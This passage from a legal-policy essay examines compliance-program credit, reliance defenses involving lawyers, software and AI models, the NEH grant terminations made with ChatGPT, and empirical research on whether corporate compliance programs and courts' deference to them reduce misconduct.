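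Eastman concludes that judges should stop reducing sentences for compliance programs, since a company can earn the reduction with one that is only "facially effective". Eastman would instead let judges weigh all the circumstances. Companies had lobbied for large reductions while the Commission was drafting the guidelines.

The sentencing data weaken this argument in one respect. Judges have almost never granted the credit, and the rules deny it in many of the cases that would worry Laufer most, such as those in which senior executives knew of the crime, so abolishing it would directly change very few fines. The paradox applies more strongly at the charging stage, where prosecutors have more to offer and outsiders see less of what prosecutors do.

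Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, identified the opposite danger in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). If a company is liable for every crime its employees commit, looking for those crimes can cost it money. Monitoring deters some employees from committing crimes, but it also produces evidence against the company when others commit them anyway.

Suppose employees commit ten crimes a year, and the authorities have a 20 percent chance of discovering each one and fining the company $1 million. The company's expected penalties are $2 million. Monitoring prevents three of the crimes but raises the chance of discovery for each of the others to 40 percent. Expected penalties rise to $2.8 million, even though employees commit fewer crimes. The company would need a discount of about 29 percent on its penalties to break even, before counting the cost of the monitoring.

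Arlen's argument is a good reason to keep some credit, but it doesn't justify credit for a program that detects nothing, because such a program creates no extra liability to offset. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), Arlen and Reinier Kraakman favored tying lighter penalties to specific steps companies take to expose crime, such as monitoring, reporting and cooperating, while keeping some penalty for the crime itself. Reporting is the easiest of these to verify, because prosecutors know whether a company came to them even if they can't tell whether its software works.

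Arlen argued in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2012) that the guidelines offer companies too little reward for detecting and reporting their own crimes. Only 1.5 percent of the organizations in Grilli and colleagues' data received the full reduction for reporting an offense. None of the 36 in fiscal year 2025 did, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations*. However, companies that report may avoid conviction and so never appear in these figures.

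The 2026 policy offers much more, but silence can still be cheaper. For example, a company might have made $10 million from a fraud and have a 20 percent chance of getting caught. If it reports the fraud and prosecutors decline to charge it, it gives up the $10 million. If it says nothing and gets caught, it gives up the $10 million and, with a culpability score of 5, pays a fine of $10 million to $20 million. The expected cost of silence is therefore $4 million to $6 million. Managers who fear prison, or who suspect that a colleague will talk, may still prefer to report.

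Credit for a compliance program would further reduce the expected cost of staying silent, which is why judges must deny it to a company that knew of an offense and unreasonably delayed reporting it. But the guidelines excuse a company from reporting if it reasonably concluded, from the information it had, that there was no offense. A company with a false pass on file could cite it as the basis for that conclusion. If the judge agreed and gave credit for the program, the expected cost of staying silent would fall to between $2.8 million and $3.6 million.

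## When relying on a lawyer, an expert or software excuses a violation

Compliance credit reduces the punishment for a violation, but a reliance defense can remove it altogether. In a reliance defense, the defendant claims to have honestly trusted somebody who said the action was legal. American courts have heard this claim about lawyers for more than a century. If they accepted it about software, a defendant whose software wrongly approved an illegal action could escape punishment entirely instead of just getting a smaller fine.

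### Trusting a lawyer

A jury convicted William Scully, a drug wholesaler, of fraud and of selling misbranded and unapproved drugs, and the judge sentenced him to 60 months in prison. The judge had not let Scully present evidence to the jury that a lawyer orally approved the transactions. An appeals court found the evidence admissible and threw out the conviction (*United States v. Scully*, Justia, 2017).

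According to the law firm Morvillo Abramowitz (2018), the trial judge had told the jury that for such a defense Scully had to produce evidence that he honestly sought a lawyer's advice before committing any of the crimes, gave the lawyer all the facts, and followed the advice in good faith, believing it was correct. The Ninth Circuit's *Advice of Counsel*, guidance for judges in the western states, adds that the advice must concern the specific thing the defendant then did. The lawyer must also be qualified to give it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Advice of Counsel Safe Harbor Has Limits* (2025).

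In the Ninth Circuit, advice of counsel is evidence of good faith, not a separate defense. A jury can weigh it when deciding what the defendant intended. It can therefore defeat a charge of fraud, which requires an intent to deceive, but it doesn't excuse a driver who speeds because a lawyer misread the limit, since speeding doesn't require intent.

The adviser does not always have to be a lawyer. The Ninth Circuit allows a similar instruction about accountants in appropriate cases. California's standard instruction on reliance on professional advice, reproduced in Justia's *CALCRIM No. 2861. Defense* (2006), requires an acquittal unless prosecutors disprove that reliance.

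### Could software take the lawyer's place?

An AI check would have the most trouble meeting the requirement that the adviser be qualified, because it has no license and no professional body can discipline it. The Federal Trade Commission settled a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a chatbot as a "robot lawyer". The agency alleged that nobody had validated the chatbot's legal work, according to *AI Chatbots*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

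A ruling on attorney-client privilege also suggests that judges won't treat a chatbot as a lawyer. Bradley Heppner, a defendant in a securities fraud case, used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on defense strategy without a lawyer's instruction. The court held that the privilege did not protect the reports, according to Mondaq's *Emerging Perils of AI Providing Legal Advice*. If someone asks a chatbot whether a plan is legal, prosecutors may therefore be able to obtain a record of the question.

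Full disclosure depends on how the software collects the facts. Nicholls and Metrey (2026), in *The Bot Said It Was Fine*, imagine a busy car dealer who asks an AI tool whether it can charge a convenience fee for bank transfers in a certain state. The question leaves out what the loan contract says and whether the customer can pay in another way for free. A lawyer would probably ask about both, but if the tool answers without asking, the dealer has not disclosed all the material facts, even though the dealer hid nothing on purpose.

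A well-designed form could work better than a conversation with a lawyer because it can withhold a pass until staff have filled in every field, and it can keep an exact, dated copy of what they entered. Nobody would have to argue about what a lawyer said, as in Scully's case. But the same copy would show that the firm entered $9 million, its training cost, when the statute required the market price.

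Actual reliance is difficult to prove for a different reason. A bank's software may clear thousands of payments a day that no employee looks at. If one of them is unlawful, nobody can truthfully claim to have read the software's pass result and believed it, though the bank can still argue that nobody there had a guilty mind. When a manager does read the result, prosecutors can ask whether the payment would have gone out anyway, and why the manager trusted the product despite the warning in its terms of use not to treat its answers as legal advice.

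Relying on software makes good faith no easier to show than relying on a lawyer does. Bloomberg Government notes that clients often want a lawyer's "imprimatur" for a deal. It cites a recent appeals court decision, *US v. Denkberg*, as a reminder that asking a lawyer doesn't by itself show that the client was unaware of a fraud.

A defendant may not need to satisfy all these conditions, however. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), an airline pilot who had stopped filing tax returns said he sincerely believed that wages were not income. The Supreme Court held that a genuine belief of this kind, even an unreasonable one, defeats a charge of willfully breaking tax law. A second jury didn't believe the pilot and convicted him again. A record of a chatbot agreeing with him might have made him more convincing, and he could have used it without claiming that the chatbot was a lawyer. But few other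 criminal laws excuse mistakes about the law this broadly.

### Directors and their experts

Company directors have broader protection. Delaware is the legal home of most large American companies, and section 141(e) of its corporation law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records or on reports from the company's officers and employees. They can also rely on anyone else the company chose with reasonable care, if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expertise.

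Software is not obviously a "person", but that may not matter if the company's top lawyer presents its findings to the board, because the directors are then relying on an officer's report. The report must have some substance. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors approved the sale of their company based largely on a 20-minute talk by its chief executive, who had not studied the terms. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the talk was not a report they could rely on. Directors may be equally unprotected if an officer tells them that a plan "passed" without knowing what the software tested.

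Under *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), shareholders can also defeat the protection by showing that the directors did not rely on the expert, or that the problem was so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent whatever the expert said.

Section 141(e) gives directors less additional protection than its wording suggests. It applies to their duties to the company and its shareholders, and doesn't protect them from prosecution. Most large companies' charters already excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but charters cannot excuse a knowing violation of the law. Passing an automated compliance check would therefore help a director mainly as evidence that they didn't know about the violation.

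### Opinions bought as insurance

In the 1990s and early 2000s, accounting and law firms sold wealthy clients tax shelters, transactions that created large paper losses at little real cost. The clients used the losses to cancel the tax on real gains. Many also received a letter in which a law firm concluded that the tax treatment would more likely than not survive a challenge. If the Internal Revenue Service later defeated the shelter, the client had to pay the tax, but reasonable reliance on the letter could excuse the penalty.

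Suppose a client uses a shelter to avoid $4 million in tax, and the authorities have a 10 percent chance of discovering and defeating it. If the penalty is 20 percent of the unpaid tax, the expected penalty is $80,000. If the letter is certain to prevent the penalty, it is worth $80,000 to the client even if nobody reads it. It also removes most of the risk, because the worst likely outcome is paying the tax the client owed all along, with interest.

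Congress restricted this use of opinion letters in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004. The rule covers certain transactions that taxpayers must report because of their potential for tax avoidance. A taxpayer cannot escape the penalty on such a transaction by relying on an opinion from an adviser who helped organize or sell the transaction, or whose fee depends on the tax benefits being upheld. The opinion also cannot rest on unreasonable assumptions or ignore relevant facts. In 2010 Congress abolished the excuse for transactions that lack economic substance, whoever wrote the opinion.

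The effect of the 2004 rule alone is hard to know, because prosecutors were pursuing the sellers at the same time. In 2005 the accounting firm KPMG admitted wrongdoing over its shelters and agreed to pay $456 million.

Few software companies take a share of the profits from the deals their products approve. But a vendor that loses customers when its product blocks too many deals has a milder version of the same conflict, and no general American law disqualifies its approvals as a defense for that reason. Legislators writing safe harbors for automated checks could copy the 2004 rule.

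### Blaming the tax software

For ordinary tax returns, the Tax Court still excuses people who reasonably relied on an adviser. Under its usual test, from *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000), the adviser must have been competent, and the taxpayer must have supplied accurate information and actually relied on the advice in good faith.

Taxpayers who blame software for their errors usually lose. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the court said that tax software is only as good as the information people put into it. In *Lam v. Commissioner* (2010), a couple compared themselves with Timothy Geithner, then Treasury secretary, who had also used tax software and made mistakes on his returns. The court upheld their penalties.

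In *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), by contrast, the judge excused a taxpayer who had made one isolated data-entry mistake while trying to report an unfamiliar kind of income. The decision came under a simplified procedure for small cases, so it sets no precedent. The judge also excused the taxpayer for having been careful, not for relying on the software as an adviser.

These cases mostly concern people who entered the wrong information or misused the program. They don't settle what should happen when someone enters everything correctly but the software gets the law wrong. An AI model that discusses a taxpayer's circumstances and recommends a deduction is more like an adviser than a calculator, but the taxpayer would still have to persuade the court that the model was competent.

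### Approval from the government's own lawyers

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advises the president and federal agencies on whether proposed actions are lawful. The executive branch treats its opinions as binding unless the president or attorney general overrules them. Officials who follow an opinion typically escape punishment even if their actions turn out to be illegal, according to *Rubber Stamp or Rule of Law?*, an analysis by POGO, an advocacy group that wants to reform the office.

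The best-known example is the advice, later withdrawn, from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel that the CIA could lawfully use interrogation methods widely regarded as torture. In 2005 Congress passed a law that made good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice an important factor in judging interrogators, and in 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder said the department would not prosecute those who had stayed within the office's guidance. The department that had approved the conduct also decided not to prosecute it, so no court had to rule on whether the opinions excused anyone.

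A pass from a private company's software doesn't put prosecutors in that position. It also wouldn't usually support a defense of entrapment by estoppel, which protects people the government itself has misled about the law. The Ninth Circuit (2022) explains that the defendant must have relied on a federal official with the power to give the advice, or on an agent the government authorized to give it. In one case, the court decided that licensed gun dealers were such agents, so a buyer who had told a dealer all the relevant facts could rely on the dealer's answer.

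A regulator's own software might qualify. If an agency hosted the preclearance system that Nay and Paredes suggest, and authorized it to tell businesses whether their plans were legal, a business that had entered all the facts would have a much stronger claim than one that had asked a commercial chatbot.

Even official approval can rest on an incomplete review. POGO reports that the Office of Legal Counsel rarely checks whether the facts behind a request are true, such as whether an emergency exists. The office approved the first Trump administration's ban on travel from several Muslim-majority countries after reviewing only the text of the order. The acting head of the Justice Department refused to implement the ban and pointed out that the review had been limited. The office also writes fewer formal opinions than it used to and often gives informal advice instead, which leaves less of a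 written record.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, rejected the government's attempt to blame an AI model. The case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, concerned the termination of more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is the federal agency that funds work in fields such as history, literature and philosophy.

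In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "to the maximum extent allowed by law". NEH staff rated each grant awarded under President Biden by how closely it related to DEI and similar subjects. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) took over. Neither had any previous experience in government or with grants.

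Fox turned to the grants that staff had marked as unrelated to these subjects. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

ChatGPT answered yes about the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and about a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It answered yes about a series of discussions on Chinese American veterans, but no about a program in which veterans and others in West Texas would discuss war literature.

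Fox copied the answers into the lists of grants to cancel. Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, did not know that ChatGPT had written the answers. He asked DOGE to spare any grant whose stated reason showed no connection with DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE then sent the termination notices under McDonald's name.

DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists. McMahon found that DOGE terminated 1,057 because of a DEI label, which could come from NEH staff or from ChatGPT. It terminated the others because the Biden administration had awarded them. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) overstates ChatGPT's role by describing its answers as the basis for all of the more than 1,400 terminations.

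McMahon found the terminations unlawful on three grounds. The government punished grantees for viewpoints it disliked, which violated the First Amendment. It chose grants to terminate based on race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics, which violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. And no statute authorized DOGE to terminate NEH's grants.

The government argued that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing, but McMahon treated ChatGPT's answers as the government's own. McMahon replied that lawyers punished by courts for citing AI-invented cases could also have said "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT," but that most of them accepted their punishment. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not name one grant that he had spared because he disagreed with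 ChatGPT, and under questioning he had defended several of its classifications.

Fox was using ChatGPT to screen grants against the president's orders. The orders allowed terminations only within the law, but there is no sign that he asked ChatGPT whether ending a grant would be lawful, so its answers did not show that the terminations were legal.

The ruling is therefore about who is responsible for an AI model's output. Its reasoning should also apply when a model finds a plan lawful, so an agency that adopts that finding would be responsible for it. But McMahon did not have to decide whether honest trust in a model can excuse someone. The government had used forbidden grounds, and sincerely trusting ChatGPT would not have made them lawful. The plaintiffs had also sued Fox and Cavanaugh only in their official capacities, and the court awarded no damages, so neither man needed a personal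 defense.

The records helped the plaintiffs. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. After the judge ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more, which revealed the use of ChatGPT. Ascher observes that such direct evidence of a discriminatory motive is extremely rare in constitutional cases. An agency could respond by asking better questions, or by keeping fewer records of what it asks. The issue will come up again, since officials have also used AI tools, including one called SweetREX, to look for regulations to repeal.

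The government appealed on July 6, 2026, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The government must obey the ruling in the meantime, as ACLS, a plaintiff, told grantees when urging them to apply for reinstatement.

### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a similar excuse. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in a civil suit that the system caused the harm autonomously. In *AI Chatbots*, a law firm predicts that courts elsewhere will probably reject the defense that "AI did it" when a company controls the tool.

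AB 316 still allows reliance defenses. Suppose a warehouse's AI agent schedules forklifts in a way that injures a visitor. The owner cannot argue that the agent acted alone. But the law preserves other defenses, including evidence that the harm was unforeseeable, so the owner can still argue that a well-tested safety check approved the schedule and that a reasonable owner would have trusted it.

### What an AI answer is worth in court

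Relying on an AI model's answer helps a defendant most when liability depends on what the defendant knew or intended, and least when liability doesn't depend on fault. American sanctions law, for example, allows civil penalties against a bank that makes a forbidden payment, even if it didn't know the payment was forbidden. A good screening program may reduce the penalty, but the program's approval of the payment doesn't excuse the violation.

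| What the defendant faces | What trust in an AI answer can do |
|---|---|
| A crime that requires intent, such as fraud | Support a claim of good faith |
| A negligence suit | Help show reasonable care |
| A civil penalty that doesn't depend on fault | Perhaps reduce the penalty |
| A claim that government action was unconstitutional | Nothing, under McMahon's ruling, if officials adopted the answer |

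No American appeals court appears to have decided whether an AI model alone can count as the professional adviser in a criminal case, the expert on whom a Delaware director relies, or the competent adviser in a tax case. It is also unsettled how much an AI model's approval would help an official sued personally by a victim. Such officials are often immune unless they violated a clearly established right, and an official might cite the model's approval as evidence that the law was unclear.

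The first premise of the argument for drift, that a pass lowers the expected penalty for breaking the law, is therefore only partly true for people who say they trusted the software. But a pass can be worth getting even if it rarely works. In the tax shelter example, a one-in-ten chance of removing the penalty would be worth $8,000 to the client, and asking an AI model might cost less than a dollar.

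## Whether compliance programs change conduct, and why courts credit them anyway

The argument for drift also assumes that courts, prosecutors and regulators can't easily tell whether a check works. Automated checks have a short record, but these authorities have been judging human compliance programs for decades. In the mid-1990s Judge Richard Conaboy, then chairman of the U.S. Sentencing Commission, told a symposium that people with high ethical standards and "carefully considered policies" can reduce corporate crime. He may be right, but a court has to be able to recognize such policies in order to reward them.

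### Why a look-alike can earn the same credit

Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argued that courts mostly can't tell whether a compliance program works. Any company can buy the outward signs of an effective program, such as a written code, training and a hotline. It is much harder to see whether these reduce violations, especially for a judge looking back after something has gone wrong. Companies therefore buy the cheapest program that looks effective.

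Suppose a company can expect to pay $1 million a year less in penalties if courts believe its compliance program is effective. An effective program costs $800,000 a year. A look-alike costs $100,000 and has the same code, training videos and hotline, but nobody with the time or authority to investigate a complaint. If courts can't tell them apart, the effective program leaves the company $200,000 better off and the look-alike leaves it $900,000 better off. The effective program would be the better buy only if courts recognized more than 70 percent of look-alikes and refused them credit. That threshold would be higher if an effective program also stopped profitable violations.

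Krawiec thought most managers sincerely wanted their companies to obey the law. But even a well-run company has to buy the standard compliance package, because any large workforce will include someone who breaks the law, and a company without the package faces harsh treatment when that happens. Krawiec cites an estimate that American companies were spending $200 million to $300 million a year on diversity training alone. *Cadillac Compliance Breakdown* puts average compliance spending by multinational companies at $3.5 million a year, and argues that most programs won't keep government investigators away, as their sellers promise.

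### What researchers found inside companies

Krawiec could find only three large studies of programs like those the sentencing guidelines recommend. None showed that the programs deter violations.

In the earliest study, from 1987, M. Cash Mathews counted the civil and administrative actions that four federal agencies took against 485 corporations from 1973 through 1980. Companies with codes of conduct faced about as many actions as companies without them. Some kinds of code were associated with more violations, including codes that made employees sign statements of compliance and codes that mentioned protecting the company's reputation. Mathews suggested that executives at law-abiding companies may feel less need to convince anyone of their good name.

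McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers (2002) compared companies' programs with their records of workplace safety violations over several years. They measured every element the guidelines then recommended except appointing a specific person to run the program. The programs had no effect on violations in general, but companies with more of the recommended elements had more willful and repeat violations, the kinds managers are most likely to know about. McKendall and colleagues speculated that companies were using the programs to hide managers' involvement or to reduce the companies' liability. However, companies often build a program because regulators have caught them, and that alone could produce the same pattern.

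Interviews suggest why a code might do so little. Mark Schwartz (2001) spoke with 57 employees at four large Canadian companies for about an hour each. They couldn't give specific examples of their company's code changing what they did, and some had never consulted it.

Christine Parker and Vibeke Nielsen surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about their compliance with competition and consumer law. They reported in 2006 that many had put compliance systems in place only partly and half-heartedly, though businesses that had faced enforcement action did more. Their 2009 paper found that formal systems were associated with somewhat better day-to-day management of compliance, but that managers' values and the resources they committed also mattered. Both papers rely on what the businesses reported about themselves.

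Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) had better data. They matched the staffing figures that 708 American workplaces reported to the government between 1971 and 2002 with the dates on which each adopted diversity measures, and looked at who became a manager afterward. Diversity training had almost no effect, and black women's chances fell slightly after it. Measures that made someone responsible for results had much larger effects. After a workplace set up a diversity committee, the odds of being a manager rose by about 19 percent for white women, 27 percent for black women and 12 percent for black men. Training also worked better in workplaces where someone had this responsibility. The study measures promotion and hiring, not unlawful discrimination, but it shows that two measures can look equally sincere and have quite different effects.

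A field experiment by Edward Chang and colleagues (2019) supports the result on training. The researchers randomly assigned about 3,000 employees of a global company to either an hour of online diversity training or an unrelated course. The training improved some attitudes but had little effect on behavior at work.

Eugene Soltes (2020) tested the hotlines of nearly 250 companies by contacting them as an employee with a concern might. He ran into obstacles at about a fifth of the companies, such as phone lines that didn't connect. Anyone reading those companies' policies would have concluded that they had a working hotline.

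### Two problems with this evidence

Except in the training experiment, companies chose their own programs. Some may have adopted one to placate regulators when they were in trouble, which would make programs look useless or harmful. Others may have been careful all along, which would make programs look better than they are. Researchers can adjust for a company's size, industry and profits, but not easily for how much its chief executive cares about the law.

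The other problem is that researchers count only the violations somebody detected. A good program can prevent some violations but expose so many of the rest that the company's record gets worse, as in Arlen's example of a company that monitors its staff. A researcher who has only the record will conclude that a hollow program works better, and a judge might too.

The evidence on safety inspections is stronger. California's inspectors chose some workplaces at random, so Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) could compare them with similar eligible workplaces that the inspectors didn't choose. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent more at the inspected workplaces. Companies rarely let anyone assign a whole compliance program at random.

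Most of these studies also record only whether a program exists. If a third of programs work well and the rest do nothing, a study that lumps them together may find no clear effect. Some programs may therefore work despite the null results. But the results still support Krawiec's point about courts. Researchers with years of data on hundreds of companies have had great trouble telling good programs from bad, and a judge with one company's file is unlikely to do better by looking at the same outward signs.

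### Programs that seem to work

Defenders of compliance programs say the record is better than this. Ethical Systems' *Compliance & Ethics Programs* concludes that the programs have been at least somewhat successful, citing the Ethics Resource Center, the Institute for Business Ethics and the Corporate Executive Board. Those bodies exist to promote or advise on such programs, so their findings deserve some skepticism. *Modeling the Message* argues more narrowly that a company's culture and its managers' behavior strongly affect whether employees obey the rules and report misconduct. It criticizes the "command and control" messages central to most programs. Krawiec would probably agree with much of this, since the studies Krawiec reviews also find that senior managers' attitudes and the company's incentives matter more than its code.

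Independent evidence comes from pollution control. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for facilities that find, disclose and fix their own violations. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, and asked which of those that promised to police themselves did so. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor records were less likely to follow through. That is a problem for any policy of offering credit to offenders who promise to reform, because those with poor records most need to change.

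In a companion paper (2011), Toffel and Short found that facilities that reported their own violations and committed to self-policing later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had meanwhile begun inspecting these facilities less often, and the results suggest that this was justified. So authorities can sometimes recognize a working program, at least when they judge it by something a facility would be reluctant to fake. Reporting a violation gives the regulator evidence against the facility, while adopting a code of conduct does not.

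Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) similarly found, in the records of a large hotline provider, that companies with heavier hotline use later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. An unused hotline is more worrying than a long list of internal complaints, though a judge might easily take the list as a sign of a bad company.

These results partly answer a question that *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) raises about Lauren Edelman's work on civil rights in the workplace: when might symbolic structures be effective? Such structures seem to work better when someone is responsible for results, employees actually use them, and a regulator keeps watching, but a policy's text doesn't show whether these conditions hold.

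### How a company policy becomes the legal standard

Courts give weight to the outward signs of a compliance program, which is odd if those signs are such weak evidence of conduct. Edelman's explanation is legal endogeneity, meaning that courts get their idea of compliance from the organizations they judge. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested this explanation on employment discrimination cases, and the law on sexual harassment illustrates each step.

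Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is ambiguous. It forbids employers to discriminate by sex, but it doesn't mention harassment or say what an employer should do about it. Employers who wanted to show that they took the law seriously and to gain some protection responded by writing antiharassment policies and setting up complaint procedures. These are symbolic structures, because they signal attention to the law whether or not they change anything.

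The structures then spread as personnel managers copied them from other companies and lawyers and consultants recommended them. Before long, an employer without them looked careless. Finally, employers' lawyers point to the structures in court, and judges accept them as evidence of compliance. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) notes that most federal judges have held leadership roles in organizations and represented large ones as lawyers, so they probably already saw such policies as what a responsible employer does when they became judges.

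The Supreme Court at first resisted giving employers credit for compliance programs. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), a bank argued that it couldn't be liable for a supervisor's harassment because it had a policy against discrimination and a grievance procedure that the employee hadn't used. The Court said that having these wasn't enough, and noted that the procedure apparently required her to complain first to the supervisor she was accusing.

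Twelve years later, in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, the Court made such procedures part of a formal defense. An employer is liable when a supervisor creates a hostile environment. But if the supervisor hasn't fired, demoted or similarly penalized the employee, the employer can avoid liability by proving both that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures or otherwise avoid the harm. The Court said that a written policy was not necessary in every case, and it never said that having one was enough. Boca Raton lost the case. The city had a policy but had not given it to its lifeguards, including Beth Ann Faragher, and the policy didn't assure employees that they could bypass a harassing supervisor.

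Many lower courts have been less demanding. Krawiec describes a 2002 case in which an appeals court ruled for an employer as a matter of law because the employer had a policy, a complaint procedure the employee hadn't used, and a two-hour training session. In a case against the supermarket chain Publix, the court held that the company didn't know about the harassment even though an employee had complained informally to three managers, because the policy named other channels for complaints. Another court held that an employer with only a general nondiscrimination policy could never show reasonable care. So some courts had come to require a harassment policy and to treat having one as nearly enough for a defense.

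*Leopold v. Baccarat*, decided by a New York federal court in 2000, went furthest in crediting a flawed policy. The employer's policy required the employee to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, who was the man she accused, and it didn't promise to protect her from retaliation. She testified that she and several coworkers had been too afraid to use it. The judge acknowledged the defects but ruled for the employer, saying that "any reasonable policy will do". In 1986, the Supreme Court had held nearly the same reporting requirement against Meritor Savings Bank.

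Lawyers and consultants then told employers that these rulings made policies and training essential, so more employers adopted them. Krawiec saw very little inquiry by courts or the legal profession into whether they prevented harassment. Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev (2019) later studied the question using data from 805 companies over 32 years. They reasoned that because women often quit after being harassed, a measure that works should be followed by a rise in the number of women managers. Training that taught managers to spot trouble and step in was followed by such a rise. Complaint procedures and training for ordinary employees were, on average, followed by declines. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that one of the main things courts look for in this defense may not help the people it should protect.

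The defense industry followed a similar process more deliberately. After a whistleblower exposed overbilling and kickbacks in the 1980s, 55 military contractors agreed to adopt ethics codes, training and hotlines, largely to fend off regulation. Their representatives then testified to the Sentencing Commission, whose first drafts had offered no reduction for compliance programs. The final guidelines closely resembled the contractors' agreement, and the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Health and Human Services later borrowed from the guidelines.

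### How often judges defer

Edelman and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Law students coded how each opinion treated 45 kinds of policy, office and procedure. A judge "deferred" if the opinion used one of these structures as evidence of nondiscrimination without seriously examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it didn't. An opinion that examined the structure even briefly before accepting it didn't count as deference.

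In one case, a hospital said it had let a worker go as part of a workforce reduction, but he was the only person it let go. The personnel director had told him that filing a grievance would be "useless", and he didn't file one. A trial court found race discrimination, but an appeals court reversed the decision, partly because he hadn't used the grievance procedure. The appeals court never asked whether the procedure worked or whether there had been a real reduction.

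Edelman and colleagues found that deference rose over time. Krieger and colleagues, using the same sample, report that trial judges deferred in 20 to 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 percent by 1999. In appeals courts the rate rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s. Deference was most common where employees had little clout and where judges had to rule on something they couldn't observe, such as an employer's intent. That is where, on Krawiec's argument, cheap signals should work best.

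Deference was also associated with employees losing. Employees won at least something in 43 percent of all opinions. The estimates of Krieger and colleagues imply that, other things being equal, an employee with an even chance of winning something would have only a 25 percent chance if the judge deferred to one structure, and a 10 percent chance if the judge deferred to two. If the judge instead examined one structure and found it adequate, the chance would be 23 percent. An unexamined structure was therefore almost as useful to the employer as one a judge had examined and approved, and judges deferred to nearly twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

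Judges may have decided for the employer first and mentioned the policy afterward. Krieger and colleagues concede that written opinions can't rule this out, but they offer some evidence against it. Deference mattered more in liberal judges' opinions than in conservative judges' opinions, the opposite of what we would expect if conservative judges were using policies as an excuse. For an employee with an even chance of winning, deference to one structure cut that chance to about 17 percent before a fairly liberal judge and 33 percent before a fairly conservative one. The pattern also held among 450 opinions on employers' requests to end a case before trial, where the law forbids judges to draw inferences against the employee. Judges who were choosing their reasons carefully would have avoided an inference that could get them reversed.

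Krieger and colleagues think many judges don't notice that they are making an inference. A formal procedure brings to mind a rational, fair employer, and such an employer seems unlikely to discriminate. They cite experiments by Cheryl Kaiser and colleagues (2013), in which white people and men who read about a company's diversity programs thought it treated minorities and women fairly, even when they also read facts showing that it had disadvantaged those groups.

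The data can't rule out a more innocent explanation. A judge who sees that an employee has a weak case has little reason to examine the employer's grievance procedure closely, so judges would defer more often in cases that employees lost, even if the policy didn't affect the rulings. The coders recorded whether judges examined a structure, not whether it was effective, and some of the policies that judges accepted without examining them must have worked. The sample stops in 1999, soon after the harassment defense appeared, and leaves out the many complaints that never produced a ruling. Some of the employees behind those complaints may have given up because a lawyer told them the employer's policy would defeat their case.

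Sentencing judges have been very different, granting credit for a program only 11 times in thirty years. This may be partly because a company at sentencing has already been convicted, so the judge knows its program failed at least once. In a discrimination case, the judge is still deciding whether anything unlawful happened, and the program serves as evidence that it didn't. A pass from an automated check would help a company most while that question is still open.

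### Software with a legal interpretation inside

Compliance software builds in somebody's interpretation of the law. Kenneth Bamberger described this in *Technologies of Compliance* (2010), about the systems that large firms use to monitor transactions, assign compliance tasks and report on risk. A law may require "reasonable" controls, but programmers can't code "reasonable", so they choose things a computer can measure, such as whether a manager reviewed an account within 30 days. Once the choice is in the code, few people at the firm know that anyone made it. Managers tend to trust the software when it reports that all is well, and regulators often lack the skill to check how it reached that result. Bamberger cited the risk models that banks relied on before the 2008 financial crisis, which gave precise answers based on doubtful assumptions.

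Bamberger didn't oppose the software, which can catch things that no human reviewer would have time to look for. Bamberger proposed that regulators help design and oversee it, so that a private company's engineers don't decide alone what the law means.

Ari Waldman connected this to Edelman's theory in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2019), which draws on interviews with people in the privacy business. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, requires companies, among other things, to build data protection into product design, but doesn't say exactly what that involves. Vendors sell software to help companies comply. A program that records consent or generates an impact assessment is much easier to write than one that decides whether a company should be collecting the data at all. Waldman argued that the vendors' products therefore turn the law into documentation tasks,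 and that customers who complete the tasks believe they have complied.

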